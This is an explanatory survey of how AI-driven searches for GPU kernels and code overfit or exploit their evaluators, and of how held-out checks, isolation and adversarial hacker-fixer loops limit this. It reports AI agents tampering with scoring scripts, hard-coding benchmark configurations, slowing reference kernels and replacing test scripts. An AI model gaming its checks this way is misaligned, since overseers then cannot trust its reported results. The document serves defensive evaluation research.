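Timing a kernel takes far less time than testing a battery, but it can still slow a search. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *GPU Forecasters* that compiling a candidate can take tens of seconds and that evaluating kernels can be ten times slower than generating them. They asked whether a language model could predict a kernel's speed from its code and indicate when to run the kernel on the GPU instead.

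The model takes a reference kernel, a new kernel and a description of the hardware, and assigns a probability to each of eight ranges of speed-up. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. A search could accept the forecast when confidence is above a chosen threshold and time the kernel otherwise.

To test the rankings, Khan and colleagues took 480 kernels with known speeds and assumed that a search would time only those with the highest forecasts. "Speed recovered" in the table compares the fastest kernel the search timed with the fastest available, averaged over searches that time between 1% and 50% of candidates. "Calibration error" is the average difference between the model's confidence and how often it was right.

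| Model | Speed recovered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 93% | 62 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 48 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83% | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 80% | 40 points |

The models that ranked kernels best had the least reliable confidence. A model can therefore put kernels in a useful order even when its confidence is a very poor guide to which forecasts to trust and when to defer to measurement.

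They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on measured speeds. When they rewarded it only for choosing the right range, high confidence became a worse guide to which forecasts had small errors. Adding a penalty based on the Brier score reversed this. For eight ranges, the score is

½ × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for the correct range and 0 for the others. A forecast that puts 90% on a wrong range and 10% on the right one gets a penalty of 0.81, while one that splits its probability equally between them gets 0.25. Training with this penalty cut the calibration error by 11 points and raised the speed recovered by 2 points. The remaining calibration error, about 34 points, is still too large for a search to take the stated confidence at face value.

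The live searches used the trained model to rank candidates but not to decide when to defer. One search timed every kernel it generated. The other generated four times as many and timed only the quarter with the highest forecasts, so both used the GPU equally often. The search with forecasts found a faster kernel on three of six tasks, tied on TriMul, and finished 5% and 7% behind on the other two. Every winning speed was measured, so an optimistic forecast couldn't inflate the result.

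Forecasting is harder when the changes are small. Among 1,347 pairs of a kernel and its rewritten version, only 3% of rewrites were at least twice as fast as the original. The best average precision at finding them was 0.31, roughly ten times that of random guessing, but often most of the flagged kernels would still be false alarms. A forecaster trained on timings can also learn the timer's systematic errors. For example, if the training data includes kernels that do work the timer doesn't measure, the forecaster may predict high speeds for similar kernels.

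### Why calibration stops holding

Even a well-calibrated surrogate can become unreliable once a search starts using it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robot policies (the programs that control robots), explains why. Researchers often calibrate such verifiers with conformal prediction. They run the verifier on held-out cases with known outcomes, record its errors, and choose a margin large enough to cover, say, 95% of them. The margin should then cover about 95% of future errors, provided that the future cases come from the same pool as the held-out ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

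An error margin that holds for most candidates may not hold for the ones a search selects. Suppose a verifier overstates quality by more than its margin in 5% of cases, and a search scores 1,000 candidates and keeps the top 10. About 50 of the 1,000 have errors larger than the margin, and the overstatement makes these more likely than the others to score very high. All 10 selected candidates could come from those 50, in which case the margin would fail for every one of them.

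Training a policy against the verifier also changes the policy's behaviour, which can make errors that were rare in the held-out set common. Recalibrating once helps only until the next round of training changes the behaviour again. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but Wan and colleagues note that these methods' guarantees apply only in the long run, so they offer little assurance for a search that stops after a few hundred real tests.

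They distinguish uses of a verifier by whether a search can exploit its errors. Average accuracy may be enough to rank a fixed set of policies produced without access to the scores. Training searches for high scores, so a single exploitable error can be enough to ruin a verifier used as the reward. A search loop that builds new candidates from high-scoring old ones is closer to the training case. Janus limits the problem by building only on candidates with real results, although its predictions still influence which candidates get those results.

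Wan and colleagues propose measuring how much of a gain is real by scoring a policy before and after training with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers not used in training. If the training verifier's score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 5, only a quarter of the gain carries over. Even that quarter might be an overestimate, because the panel could share the training verifier's mistakes. Wan and colleagues found no study that had made this measurement for a learned robot verifier.

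## How much do held-out golden checks help?

A golden measurement kept out of the search gives a score for the final winner that selection hasn't inflated. Using the measurement to choose among finalists or steer the search makes it less protective, because candidates can adapt to the check whenever its results influence the search. In any role, it catches only the errors that it doesn't share with the surrogate.

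### Reporting, choosing and steering

Timing the winner of the earlier 100-kernel example again, with independent error, would correct its average reported speed-up from 9.0% to 2.8%, but users would still get the same kernel. Finding a better kernel requires golden measurements of several candidates, and the highest measurement will again be somewhat too high.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, used a held-out check only for reporting. An AI agent ran three searches, totaling 661 experiments, for better ways to combine economists' forecasts of euro-area growth. The searches scored each method on data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches ended, and scored each winner once. In the search period, the three winners' errors were 14%, 49% and 19% smaller than those of a simple average of the forecasts. In the held-out period,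 two were still smaller, by 5.5% and 19%, and the third was 9% larger. With only 36 quarters of held-out data, none of these differences is statistically clear. The language model may also have learned about some of those years in training.

An economist who now adopts the second method because it did best in 2017–2025 is using the check to choose a method, and would need new data for an unbiased estimate of its performance.

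A standard bound shows how quickly the protection can weaken. Suppose the check averages scores between 0 and 1 over n independent cases, and its answers could have led the process to any of M candidates. As Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) state the result in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, the final candidate's held-out score then differs from its true average by at most

√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

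with probability at least 1 − δ. The table applies this to 1,000 held-out cases at 95% confidence.

| Use of the check | M | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Report on one winner | 1 | 4.3 points |
| Choose among 12 finalists | 12 | 5.6 points |
| Steer with 200 yes-or-no answers | 2²⁰⁰ | 27 points |
| Steer with 200 full-precision scores | up to 2¹²⁸⁰⁰ | no useful limit |

Each yes-or-no answer doubles M, because the search can then go one of two ways. A full-precision score counts as 64 such answers. These limits cover the worst case, and ordinary searches usually do much better.

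### How a search can overfit answers it never sees

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. Imagine that the hidden answers are 4,000 coin flips:

1. Submit 400 random lists of guesses. Their scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.
2. Keep the 200 or so lists that scored at least 50%. These average about 50.6%.
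3. For each flip, take the majority guess of the lists you kept.

The resulting list gets about 57% of the hidden flips right, but only 50% of any new ones. Each list that survives step 2 matches the hidden flips slightly better than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Starting with 1,600 lists raises the score on the hidden flips to about 64%. The overstatement grows like √(k/n) for k submissions and n cases.

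The same thing can happen to an honest analyst. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the held-out data.

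### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when it is a clear improvement. It tracks errors, so lower is better:

1. Compare the new candidate's held-out error with the best figure released so far.
2. If the new error is lower by more than a set step, release it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, release the old figure again.

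In the coin-flip attack, only about seven of the 400 random lists would set a new best even without a minimum step. The attacker couldn't rank the other lists, and a vote among those seven would score only two or three points above 50%.

With a suitable step, the Ladder's error in estimating the best candidate's score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the submissions are chosen. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/2). Because k appears only inside a logarithm, ten times as many submissions add little to the error. A version with no settings to tune uses a step of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new candidate and the previous one.

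Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, called Thresholdout, also answers questions about candidates that aren't the best so far. For each question, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data:

1. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that they roughly agree.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus random noise and uses up one of B allowed corrections.
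3. When no corrections are left, it stops answering.

To answer m questions to within τ, with a failure probability of at most β, it needs a held-out set of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as B grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout essentially eliminated the overfitting.

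The training data only supplies first estimates, and Dwork and colleagues note that any other source would do. A search could use its surrogate score instead. But each exploit that opened a wide gap would use up a correction, so a search that kept finding exploits would soon run out of corrections.

The guarantees can also require impractical amounts of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the Ladder needs about a million cases to guarantee an error of 0.01, and notes that a participant can defeat it by opening a new account for every submission. A search with many parallel chains would have the same weakness if each chain had its own Ladder and the chains shared results. According to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), even strengthened versions remain vulnerable unless organisers limit the number of submissions.

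Kernel benchmarks are much smaller than these sizes. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) considers a ten-round search scored on three configurations, such as three array sizes. The bound guarantees nothing in this case, even if the search receives only one yes-or-no answer per round. Guaranteeing the score to within a tenth of its range would take about 530 configurations with yes-or-no answers, or about 67,000 if the search receives full scores.

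Results in practice have been better than the worst case. Bertran and colleagues let agents based on Claude Opus develop machine-learning models on eight datasets and told them only whether each model beat the best so far. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. This yes-or-no Ladder also has a tighter guarantee if it stops after a few improvements. With 5,000 cases, 50 questions and at most seven improvements, the error is at most 4.7 points.

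Overfitting did appear when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. AIRA2's hidden data, however, remained reliable through 72 hours of reuse. Using a hidden set to guide an agent therefore seems fairly safe when the set contains thousands of cases and the agent can't read them.

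### Errors that both sets share

More held-out data doesn't help with an error that the surrogate and the golden check have in common. Suppose the surrogate score is V = q + c + u and the held-out score is G = q + c + w, where q is true quality, c is the shared error, and u and w are separate errors. Then

V − G = u − w.

The shared error cancels in the difference between the two scores, so they can agree closely while both are far too high. A search that raises V by raising c will also raise G.

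Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) saw this with coding agents in *EVILGENIE*. They gave OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI 154 hard contest problems, and hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three used heuristics that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

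Three other heuristic programs from Claude Code passed every test, visible and hidden, because the original tests covered the possible inputs poorly. One heuristic in the study solved small inputs correctly and printed 0 for all large ones. If nearly every large input in the test collection has the answer 0, randomly splitting the collection into visible and hidden tests gives both halves the same weakness.

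A language-model judge that read the code did better. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little to the judge, though they still recommend them as a first filter that takes little compute. The evidence is limited because there were only 12 confirmed cases and people didn't review most of the submissions that no method had flagged. Contest programs are also short, which makes them easier to judge. SpecBench's hidden tests revealed more because they combined features that the visible tests checked separately.

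Kernel benchmarks can have the same blind spot. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that popular benchmarks check each kernel on inputs of one fixed shape. A kernel that mishandles a leftover partial block of data can pass at that shape and fail at others, and held-out inputs of the same shape wouldn't reveal the bug. In a collection of 24 kernels, tests with varied shapes and a more precise reference caught all nine buggy kernels and passed all 15 correct ones.

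### Kernels tuned to the benchmark

Gallego's held-out checks were of a different kind from the search's own tests and caught far more. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rewrote kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple M1 Pro chip. Each search ran for 10 to 15 rounds and kept a new kernel only if it improved the score. Gallego then tested each winning kernel on a configuration the search had not used, such as a new size, a different number system or less evenly distributed data.

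The searches produced 53 winners that were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the search's configurations. On the held-out configuration, 16 of them (30%) gave wrong answers or failed to be 5% faster:

- Nine favoured the measured configurations at the expense of others. One was 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel when a parameter d was 2, as in every search test, but only 0.90 times as fast in the held-out test, where d was 3.
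- Two gave wrong answers in code that the search had never run.
- Three used strategies that suited the search's sizes or data. One speed-up fell from 6.87 to 1.02 when the data became uneven.
- Two were harmless, because the starting kernel was already close to the hardware's limit in the held-out test.

Without the harmless cases, the failure rate is 26%. No prompt encouraged the models to exploit the benchmark. Each result comes from a single search on one chip, so the rate is only a rough guide. When Gallego repeated three of the searches, one lost its original speed-up altogether.

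All nine kernels in the first group gave correct answers, so a held-out check of correctness alone would have passed them, but eight were slower than the starting kernel. A judge reading the code would also have missed some. One had no suspicious branch to notice. Opus had rewritten a subroutine that each thread ran three times in the search's tests and 15 times in the held-out test. The extra copies overflowed the chip's fastest storage, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the starting kernel's speed.

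Three task descriptions accidentally named the held-out configuration. In repeat searches with those descriptions, four of the nine winners contained a special case for it, and none of those four did after Gallego removed the disclosure. On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speed-up fell from 2.31 to 0.68 after the removal, while Opus and Gemini went from failing to passing. The overall pass rate barely changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight of nine without it. The experiment shows that a disclosed check can end up testing code written for it, but not how often this inflates the result.

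Hiding the configuration isn't enough if a model can guess it. One winner had a special case for the held-out size even when that size wasn't disclosed, because it is part of a public standard. Gallego therefore advises varying something that a program can't enumerate. Ten special cases can cover every modulus in a short list of cryptographic standards, but only 0.01% of 100,000 possible sizes. Grid sizes of 192 and 1,536 exposed kernels with special cases for 256, 1,024 and 2,048. A kernel that relies on evenly distributed data needs no special cases, so catching it requires data with a different distribution.

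*Metal-Sci* (2026), which introduced the scientific tasks, describes a case in which the kernel with the highest search score failed the held-out check. The search used dimensions 8, 16 and 32, and the held-out dimension was 24. Of the three models' kernels, Opus's scored highest in the search, at 0.093, but it treated 24 as 32 and failed. GPT-5.5's scored lowest, at 0.063, partly because it included a separate case for 24. At that dimension, it ran 18.6 times as fast as the starting kernel.

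Gallego used the held-out test only to report on winners, so the test couldn't improve the selection. Gallego traced three searches round by round. In each, the search and held-out scores moved together until a kernel tuned to the benchmark took the lead, and then the held-out score fell. Using the held-out test to choose between the winner and earlier versions would probably have recovered a better kernel.

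### Do surrogate gains predict golden gains?

Golden tests are expensive, so people want to know when they can rely on the surrogate alone. Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, such as a blood marker that a trial measures instead of survival. Patients with better marker readings may live longer even if a drug that improves the marker doesn't prolong life. Statisticians therefore distinguish two properties:

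- Unit-level surrogacy, in the sense defined by the statistician Ross Prentice, means that once you know a patient's marker reading, knowing which treatment the patient received tells you nothing more about the outcome.
- Trial-level surrogacy means that, across many trials, a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on survival.

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, proves that either can hold without the other and argues that trial-level surrogacy is the one that matters for deciding whether to release a change to an AI product. Each past change counts as one trial, with one surrogate gain and one golden gain. For kernels, a team could collect past rewrites and compare each one's isolated speed-up with its effect on the whole program.

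Noise makes this relationship look weaker than it is. If R² is the squared correlation between the true gains, the measured value tends towards

κ_S × κ_G × R²,

where κ_S and κ_G are the shares of the variance in measured surrogate and golden gains that come from real differences. With shares of 0.8 and 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 0.24. Subtracting the known measurement variances before calculating the correlation corrects for this.

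The corrected relationship gives a rule with three outcomes. In Schultzberg's main example, a team accepts changes with a surrogate gain above 2.94 points, rejects those below −3.02 and runs a golden test on the rest. The chance that an accepted change has no benefit or does harm is then at most 10%. Even with this fairly strong relationship, 80% of changes need the golden test. The rule assumes normally distributed effects and a well-estimated relationship. In simulations with 100 past changes and a target error rate of 5%, the true error rate exceeded the target about a fifth of the time.

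A precise surrogate can still be useless. Schultzberg tested the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. The surrogate was a language model's rating of how informative each headline was, and the golden metric was clicks. Both were measured fairly precisely, but the corrected R² was 0.023. The rule would have accepted a headline without a live test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Informativeness and clicks are different goals, so a rating aimed at clicks might have done better.

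The method works only if new changes resemble the past ones, so a team that applies it to search winners should build its record from the winners of earlier searches. Once a team accepts high-scoring changes without golden tests, it stops adding to the record the kind of changes that matter most. Schultzberg recommends testing a random share of them anyway, to detect whether the relationship between surrogate scores and golden results has changed.

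### Spending 24 golden timings

Suppose a search leaves 12 finalists whose surrogate scores are too close to separate. Their true speed-ups have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and so does the random error of one golden timing. The budget allows 24 timings. The table gives the winner's expected gain over the average finalist, in percentage points.

| How to spend the timings | True gain | Reported gain |
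|---|---|---|
| All 24 on one finalist | 0 | 0 |
| 4 on each of 6 finalists | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 2 on each of 12 finalists | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 1 on each of 12, then 12 on the winner | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 on each of 12, 2 more on the best 4, then 4 on the winner | about 2.75 | about 2.75 |

In the last two rows, the reported gain uses only the winner's final timings, which played no part in choosing it. The plan in the last row selects slightly better than timing every finalist twice, because it doesn't re-time finalists that did badly in the first round. The four timings it saves for the end give an estimate of the gain that is free of selection bias, with a standard error of 1 point. A team that needs a more precise estimate can move timings from the middle stage to the end, but its choice of winner will be somewhat less reliable.

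The finalists should come from different branches of the search. If they are near-copies whose true speed-ups have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, timing all 12 twice gains less than 0.3 points. An exploit in one is also likely to be in the rest, which would leave the team with no sound kernel to use instead.

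## How can the evaluator itself be made harder to exploit?

The most useful fix is to calculate the score somewhere the candidate can't reach, which blocks most known exploits with modest overhead. Measuring run time more carefully reduces noise, and deliberately attacking the evaluator before a search starts can expose flaws that isolation doesn't fix. None of these changes helps if the evaluator measures the wrong quantity.

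### Timing against a baseline

The simplest defence against random error is to repeat the measurement. The benchmark for *rl-triton* (2026), a library of GPU kernels for reinforcement learning, warms each kernel up with 20 runs, times the next 50 separately and takes the median. It does this five times and reports the lowest of the five medians. This discards whole trials that interference slowed down. For the winning TriMul kernel, all 350 runs would take about 0.4 seconds, much less than start-up and compilation usually take.

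Repetition doesn't remove an error that all the runs share, such as a hot processor. Timing a baseline under the same conditions can. Suppose each timing has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors in the candidate's and baseline's timings have correlation ρ. The error in the difference between them then has standard deviation

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

With σ at 3 percentage points, this is 4.2 points if the two timings are unrelated and 1.3 points if ρ is 0.9. It would take ten times as many unrelated timings to get the same precision. But pairing requires the evaluator to time the baseline again for every candidate.

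*Duet Benchmarking* (2020) applies this idea to rented cloud machines by running two versions of a program at the same time. In *The Early Microbenchmark Catches the Bug* (2023), each version gets half the machine, so a disturbance affects both. Two kernels running together on a GPU would compete for memory, so kernel benchmarks alternate between them. *What Irregularity Costs* also rotates which program goes first, then compares the first half of each program's timings with the second half to check that drift has cancelled out.

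The GPU should run nothing else during the timing. An unrelated job once made a kernel in that study appear to take 4.455 milliseconds instead of 0.044, and the result looked plausible. *KREX* showed that only the timed loop needs exclusive use of the GPU, so other jobs can run the rest of the time.

Some of these practices also reduce systematic error. *CANN Bench* runs heavy calculations until the chip settles at its sustained clock speed, and starts a fresh process for each kernel so that one test doesn't affect the next. It also records which software release produced each baseline time and provides a tool for updating them, since an outdated baseline would make every new kernel look better than it is. Using new random inputs for each run prevents kernels from reusing saved answers, but it takes extra time because the evaluator has to generate the inputs and calculate the correct outputs.

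### Locking the evaluator

Careful timing is no help if the candidate can rewrite the timer. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested agents that could edit every file in their workspace, including the script that calculated their score. The agents used two small language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, and worked on three machine-learning tasks. Scripted attacks showed what each protection blocks:

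| Protection | Tampering with the evaluator succeeds | Reading test data in training succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A clean outside copy calculates the score | 0% | 100% |
| Training code can't open test files | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

They then told agents to improve the score, without suggesting that they cheat. The agents tampered with the evaluator in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. Locking the evaluator eliminated successful tampering and made the median run 25–31% longer. Most of the added time came from the extra evaluations and checks that active agents trigger. When an agent changed nothing, full protection added only about 2% to the run time.

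The fall to zero follows almost directly from the design, because the reported score now comes from the clean copy, whatever the agent does to its own copy. The 50% figure is less informative than it looks. It was exactly 50% for both models, and each model ran equally often in two agent designs, so one design may have tampered every time and the other never. Larger models could behave differently from these two.

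In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) used a search to improve a coding agent's harness. Functional tests checked whether the code worked, and a known attack on each task checked whether it was secure. When they deliberately removed the protections around the grader, the agent edited the grading script and the run reported 100% on every measure. Isolation doesn't, however, stop a candidate from exploiting the test cases themselves.

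With the protections back in place, the tests ran in a container without network access and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. One version of the search still reported 100% for function, security and the two combined, although the winning harness's code was not secure. The original harness had scored 46.7% for the two combined on the same 30 tasks.

This version showed the grader's raw error messages to the language model that proposed changes. It accepted any new harness whose functional pass rate hadn't fallen. Yu and colleagues blame the acceptance rule, which relied on the same tasks that supplied the feedback. Code can block one known attack per task and still be insecure, and a search that has information about how each attack fails can learn to produce such code.

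They recommend judging security on held-out tasks. Their own method blocked 93.3% of attacks both on the search tasks and on held-out tasks with familiar kinds of flaw, but 66.7% on held-out tasks with unfamiliar kinds. The original harness also blocked fewer attacks on the unfamiliar tasks (46.7%) than on the search tasks (56.7%), so some of the drop occurred because those tasks are harder.

### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

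People usually repair an evaluator after someone notices an exploit. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the search for exploits and the repairs. They first asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks, and found that 323 of the tasks (16%) had a verifier the models could fool. Their loop gives three roles to AI agents:

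1. A hacker gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer edits the verifier to reject the exploit.
3. A solver then attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the edit only if the solver passes.

The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or ten rounds have passed. The hacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers share their edits across tasks. One hacker saw in the code that a kernel's speed-up is the reference's time divided by the kernel's time, so slowing the reference also raises the speed-up. It made the reference do useless multiplications before each timed run and reported a 93,862-fold speed-up. A stronger model that couldn't see the code didn't find this trick in 49 attempts.

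Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the hacker and fixer, then attacked the repaired verifiers with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the known exploits, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions from public reports that they had not used in the loop.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
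| Known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

One reason for the difference is that KernelBench's tasks share one verifier, so a repair found on any task protects them all, while the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks each need different checks. The final verifier for the KernelBench task used in the test contained edits from 13 other tasks and none from its own. The KernelBench test was also more lenient, since it counted an attack only if the reported speed-up was at least 12x. A trick that falsely doubled a kernel's reported speed would mislead a search but wouldn't appear in the table.

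The known Terminal-Bench exploits also attack the computer that runs the tests instead of the tests' logic. In one, the agent leaves behind a background program that waits for the test script and replaces it with one that awards full marks. The original script never runs, so better checks inside it can't help much. This exploit succeeded 87% of the time before hardening and 73% after.

Hardening can also make a verifier reject good work. On KernelBench, the team saved time by using the benchmark's reference program as the solver. The reference never uses the standard method of loading custom GPU code, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked that method. The final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest kernel. After seeing one of the rejected kernels, a fixer relaxed two rules, which restored the 98% in the table without letting any attack through. Relaxing the same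 rules in the round-five verifier let 61% of the unhinted attacks succeed, so a rule that rejects honest work may also be blocking exploits.

### Weaker defenders and stronger attackers

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first dealt with the shared computer. Before the loop starts, their system moves the verifier to a separate container and copies over only the files it needs for scoring. A kernel still has to run during the test, so for KernelBench a separate process measures GPU time.

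The defenders were GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, both weaker than the three models that attacked the finished verifiers. The table gives the results for one attacker, Claude Opus 5.

| Attacks that succeeded | Original | After isolation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, no hints | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Terminal-Bench, known exploits | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench, attacker can read the verifier | 99% | 96% | 63% |
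| KernelBench, no hints | 93% | 3% | 0% |
| KernelBench, known exploits | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacker can read the verifier | 98% | 92% | 81% |

Isolation provided most of the protection against attackers who couldn't see the verifier. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop on Terminal-Bench without isolation, 82% of attacks using known exploits still succeeded, which supports the explanation that the shared computer had limited the earlier loop. The loop helped more than isolation, which did little, against attackers who could read the verifier, but the three attackers on KernelBench still succeeded in 44–81% of attempts.

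One KernelBench task, averaging a large array along one dimension, shows why a single round of repairs isn't enough. The hacker first replaced the saved correct answers with zeros and returned zeros. After one repair, it copied the saved answers, and after another, it altered the reference program. It then returned correct results during the correctness check and zeros during timing. When the fixer made the verifier check every timed result, the hacker calculated one correct answer and reused it. The last repair supplied a new input for every run. Each input took up about 8 gigabytes, so the verifier had to create and discard inputs one set at a time.

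To protect honest solutions, the system reviews each patch, replays solutions that passed earlier and has a new solver try the task. Removing these checks lowered the share of honest attempts that passed on Terminal-Bench from 91% to 71%. Model costs were modest, averaging $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task.

These results may overstate how well the verifier would hold up in a search loop. Opus made 159 unhinted attempts on the hardened KernelBench tasks and none succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as 1.9%. A search that tests 25,600 candidates could find exploits far rarer than that. It also gets a score for each candidate, which can reveal how the verifier behaves even if its code is hidden. However, the attackers were told to cheat, while most candidates in an ordinary search come from a model trying to do the task.

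### Advice from Google and NIST

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends several simple precautions: rejecting programs that call risky functions, confirming that the program changed only the code it was allowed to change, and putting the scoring code in a file the language model can't see. The results for Opus support hiding the code, but the defenders should be able to read it. When Zeng and colleagues hid the verifier from their own hacker, attackers who could read the finished Terminal-Bench verifier succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% when the hacker could read it too.

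Some of the guide's other checks don't suit kernels. It suggests running a program twice on the same input and comparing the outputs, which catches random answers but not saved ones. It also treats a run that finishes in microseconds as suspicious, but many legitimate kernels are that fast, so the physical speed limits described earlier are a better test.

An evaluator can follow the guide's advice to fix random seeds and still use new inputs for every run. It generates a different input for each run and gives the candidate and the baseline the same sequence. This makes the comparison fair, and saved answers don't help the candidate unless it can predict the sequence.

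In December 2025 CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, published advice for people who test AI agents. It defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood it. Like Google, CAISI recommends protecting the scoring files and adding checks the agent doesn't know about. It puts more weight on reading records of the agents' actions, with several AI models flagging suspicious cases for people to examine. Its reviewers became more reliable once they had each task's intended solution.

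A search for new designs has no intended solution to compare against, and 25,600 records are too many for a person to read. Reviewing only the winner and the candidates it came from is more practical.

CAISI also warns that strict rules can distort a test. Its instructions for one cybersecurity benchmark had forbidden looking up any extra information, although human researchers would normally download the software's source code and inspect it. The new rules allow this but still forbid looking up a ready-made attack. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but allows software installation and access to approved websites in its cybersecurity tests.

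### A secure score for the wrong quantity

Hardening removes only the exploits that someone has found, and some tasks have no secure check. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Zhong and colleagues point out that, from inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. Changing the verifier cannot fix this, so the task needs a different test environment.

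Even a perfectly secure timer can reward a kernel speed-up that users would never notice. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) addresses this by running each kernel inside a working AI framework. A separate program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the response, which is closer to what users care about. This measurement also includes work hidden in another thread, GPU queue or process, because the response has to wait for it.

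The drawback is that small gains become hard to detect. If each test has a random error of 2 percentage points, a saving of 0.6%, as in the earlier example, would reach twice its standard error only after about 90 unpaired tests of each kernel. That is too slow for every candidate in a large search, but it may be practical for a few finalists.
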